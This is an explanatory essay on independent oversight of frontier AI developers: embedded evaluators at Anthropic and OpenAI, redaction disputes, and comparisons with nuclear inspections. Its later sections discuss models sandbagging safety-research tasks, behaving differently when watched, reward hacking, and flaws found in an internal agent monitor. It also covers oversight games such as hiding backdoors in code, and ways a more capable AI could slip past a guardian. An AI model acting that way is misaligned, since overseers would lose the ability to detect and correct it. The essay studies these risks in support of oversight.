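METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already tried a closer arrangement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

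On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun. Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

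METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to cut information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, but Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of the categories, EconoTimes reports.

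OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate job:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results.
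- Transluce is spending six weeks on whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can have confidential information removed and ask for a delay. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

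Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but says they fall short of Altman's promise, and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

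The restriction on conversations is a serious weakness because an inspector who knows less than the inspected party depends on insiders to say where to look, as Pasechnik did for the teams that visited Soviet biological institutes. Insiders with something awkward to report are unlikely to want their employer present at the start of the conversation.

### What Anthropic removed

The first large test of the redaction rules came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, which was more than the terms announced in October allowed. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to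 withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 140 working days, and included some fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

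Anyone setting a compute threshold needs this sort of information, most of all the rate at which developers learn to do more with the same chips. The material Anthropic removed included METR's estimates of that rate. The inspector saw the figures, but a regulator reading the report would still have to guess the rate.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide it. White (2026) accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, arguing that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

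Byrne's distinction is sound, and the IAEA relies on it. The agency keeps many details of its inspections from the public, but it could show the satellite photographs of North Korea in a closed session to its Board of Governors, which has to decide what to do about a finding. METR has no equivalent body to report to.

### An assessor's rights and an inspector's

| | IAEA inspector | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
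|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | A binding agreement between the state and the agency | The company's voluntary commitment | Agreements with the company for pilot assessments |
| What they may see | Declared material at agreed points, and more under an Additional Protocol | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | What OpenAI agrees each assessment needs |
| Who may cut or delay findings | Nobody outside the agency | Anthropic may cut set categories, which it interprets itself | OpenAI may cut confidential information and ask for delays |
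| If the company or state refuses | The board can report the state to the UN Security Council | METR can describe its limits publicly | Apollo, at least, can describe its limits publicly |

METR's staff at Anthropic may have better day-to-day access than a nuclear inspector, who cannot expect a plant's engineers to treat him as a colleague. But unlike the inspector, METR has no authority of its own.

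Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. Gyges also says METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The essay came out a month before the October announcement, but its objection about authority still holds. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which METR could report but not prevent.

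The objection about independence is harder to judge. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. An IAEA inspector does not have to worry that a frank report will end the agency's right to inspect.

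Companies can also choose their inspectors. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A state can refuse a particular IAEA inspector but cannot choose a different agency. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law could make access compulsory, but the assessors would still have to understand what they found.

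### When the description of a task changes the work

Full access to a model would not make inspecting it easy. A hypothetical model might quietly do worse work on one kind of task. In matched coding tasks, it might complete 30 per cent of the graded items when the instructions describe the work as product development, but only 20 per cent when they describe it as safety research.

A monitor would have trouble noticing the extra failures. Even in the better case, the model leaves 70 per cent of the items unfinished, so a single unfinished item proves nothing. Similarly, the measurement error of a large reprocessing plant can conceal a small theft of plutonium. A monitor could detect the extra failures only by comparing many results. If each item were an independent trial, the difference between completion rates of 20 and 30 per cent would reach two standard deviations with about 150 items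 of each kind. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so a real comparison would need more.

A less capable guardian could make this comparison, because it only has to count results that someone can grade. But it needs some idea of which change of wording matters. Staff who notice odd behaviour in their daily work might give it a lead.

Such a gap could be an accident of training, so it would not prove that the model was trying to outwit an inspector. An inspector would care less about the reason than about the model doing worse work without any disclosure in its output.

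Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being tested or overseen affects its behaviour. That work also found that, during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

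An instrument that examined the model itself instead of its behaviour would avoid part of the problem. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent and how the model uses them. Goodfire specialises in this work. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

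Assessors can at least look for weaknesses in the company's monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. Finding such vulnerabilities takes good security engineers, but they do not need to know how to build the models.

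### Answers that arrive with a certificate

In some fields a weak checker can reliably catch a much stronger party's mistakes. A person looking for the factors of 8,633 might have to divide it by 24 prime numbers to find one that works, but anyone who is given the factors 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. The two numbers are a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes a claim much easier to check than to discover.

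Proof-checking software applies this idea to mathematics. The author writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean rejects it if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The part of the software that people have to trust can be small, and the checking takes no insight into why the theorem is true. The check is the same whether a student, a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, and whether or not the author was honest.

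Proof-checking software can verify proofs that experts cannot fully check themselves. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were only 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then rewrote it in a form that software could check, and finished in 2014. AI models now write proofs of theorems that no mathematician had proved, and software checks these in the same way.

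A checker does not always have to be as capable as the party it checks. A guardian could accept a powerful model's work only when it comes with a certificate it can check, such as a proof that a program meets its specification. People would still have to write the specification, and a harmful program could satisfy a careless one.

No such certificate exists for the claim that a model is safe. Nobody has defined "safe" exactly, since it depends on how people will use the model's answers and what harm would follow. Even a narrower claim, such as that a model will never give certain instructions, covers every possible input. A model that reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 could receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of just 100 units. A proof could in principle cover all of them without trying each one, as a proof in algebra covers all numbers. But it would have to exploit some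 structure in the model, and a large model's billions of weights come from training rather than from a developer's design. Developers cannot say in detail why those weights work.

An inspector can't rely on the model's own explanation instead, because it may be mistaken or dishonest, and the inspector has no fixed rules for testing it. It is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because one recorded break-in proves that the model can break in, but it might still be able to after any number of failed attempts.

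Apollo's work at OpenAI is the nearest available alternative. It divides the question into four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would detect it. Each claim is more precise than a claim that the model is safe, and assessors can collect evidence on each. But the first three claims are about something not happening, and the evidence for them depends partly on the fourth. If a model can subvert its controls without visible reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use is weaker evidence.

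### Measuring the effect of a capability gap

Most oversight lies somewhere between checking a proof and taking a stranger's word. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change as the system it oversees gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between two AI models and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the opponent's rating is higher by D points, the weaker player's chance of winning is

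P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With equal ratings this is 50 per cent, and with a gap of 400 points it is 1 in 11, about 9 per cent.

The researchers gave each model a rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as evader in each game. They expected skill to rise with general ability only between the point where a model is able to play and the point where further ability no longer helps. After checking this on a version of Nim, a simple game of taking counters from piles, they applied it to four games closer to oversight. In Mafia, players try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, one side argues for a wrong answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a deliberate flaw in a program and another looks for it. Wargames simulates a military conflict.

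"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" studies nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. It tests oversight in four games. For a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the estimated chances of success were 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. These chances fall further as the gap widens.

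An invented example shows when intermediate steps help. Suppose the rules give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, and the system it checks is 400 points stronger. A single check then succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each check spans a gap of 200 points and succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four checks spanning 100 points each, all four succeed 52 per cent of the time, because there are more chances to fail. If the overseer has no advantage from the rules, a single check succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two checks both succeed 6 per cent of the time, so the extra step makes oversight less reliable.

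At the same gap in general ability, a guardian's chance of success is about five times higher in Debate than in Wargames. Its chances therefore depend heavily on which game it can make the other side play. Nuclear inspectors did well largely because the rules favored them. They chose containers at random after the operator had filled them, and the zero-knowledge checks proposed for warheads would likewise make a cheater commit to the deception before the inspector chooses.

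The percentages are a poor guide to real inspections. In the games, models played assigned roles under fixed rules, whereas a real developer or model can look for moves that nobody listed. The ratings also compress general ability into one number, though a model may be much better at programming than at persuasion. For both reasons, the real odds could be worse for the guardian. But a real guardian can inspect repeatedly, bring in people and records from outside the game, and stop the project on suspicion alone. The study is better evidence that a capability gap hurts the guardian than of how much it would hurt in any particular case.

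### Routes nobody imagined

Many people who worry about very capable AI argue that it would defeat a less capable guardian, even if no one can say how. A club player can likewise be sure of losing to a world chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. IAEA analysts list acquisition paths and look for signs of each, and an AI guardian would do something similar. According to the argument, a more capable AI would then take a path that is not on the list. Adding more paths does not answer this, since a guardian that could list them all would not be the less capable party.

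The nuclear record gives this some support. Iraq used an enrichment method that experts had discounted, even though Iraq was no more capable than they were. An AI more capable than its inspectors should find such oversights more often.

The main reply is that a guardian doesn't have to foresee a particular route if every route requires something it can monitor. All routes to a nuclear bomb need enriched uranium or plutonium, and even Iraq's unexpected method needed a 175-megawatt substation. Similarly, any developer, however clever, needs chips, electric power and people to train a dangerous AI model.

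That is true, but the guardian also needs to know how much of each is enough. For plutonium, physics sets a minimum. A skilled designer can make a bomb with less than a beginner needs, but nobody can make one from a gram, however skilled. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for computation. The amount needed for a given capability has been falling severalfold a year, and a more capable developer would presumably find savings sooner. The reply is therefore strong while dangerous models need tens of thousands of chips, and much weaker once they need a few hundred.

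Counting chips also applies mainly to building a new model, because a model that already exists has its chips and power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own and were already running, so inspectors with a perfect inventory of the company's chips would have found nothing wrong.

People may be the most valuable of the three things to watch, because they can reveal what they know. Defectors exposed Biopreparat and much of what Iraq was still hiding in 1995. But as AI takes over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who could reveal it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. So for now, a secret project at the frontier needs researchers who understand what they are working on.

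A guardian can also limit what a model can reach, without predicting what it would do there. The American inspectors at Votkinsk did something similar by measuring the wagons that left the plant. With a model, the guardian would control its connections to other computers and check its output. This blocks many routes that nobody has thought of. But people build these models to use their output, so the guardian has to let some of it through, and there is no agreed measurement, like the length of a wagon, for telling a harmful answer from a useful one.
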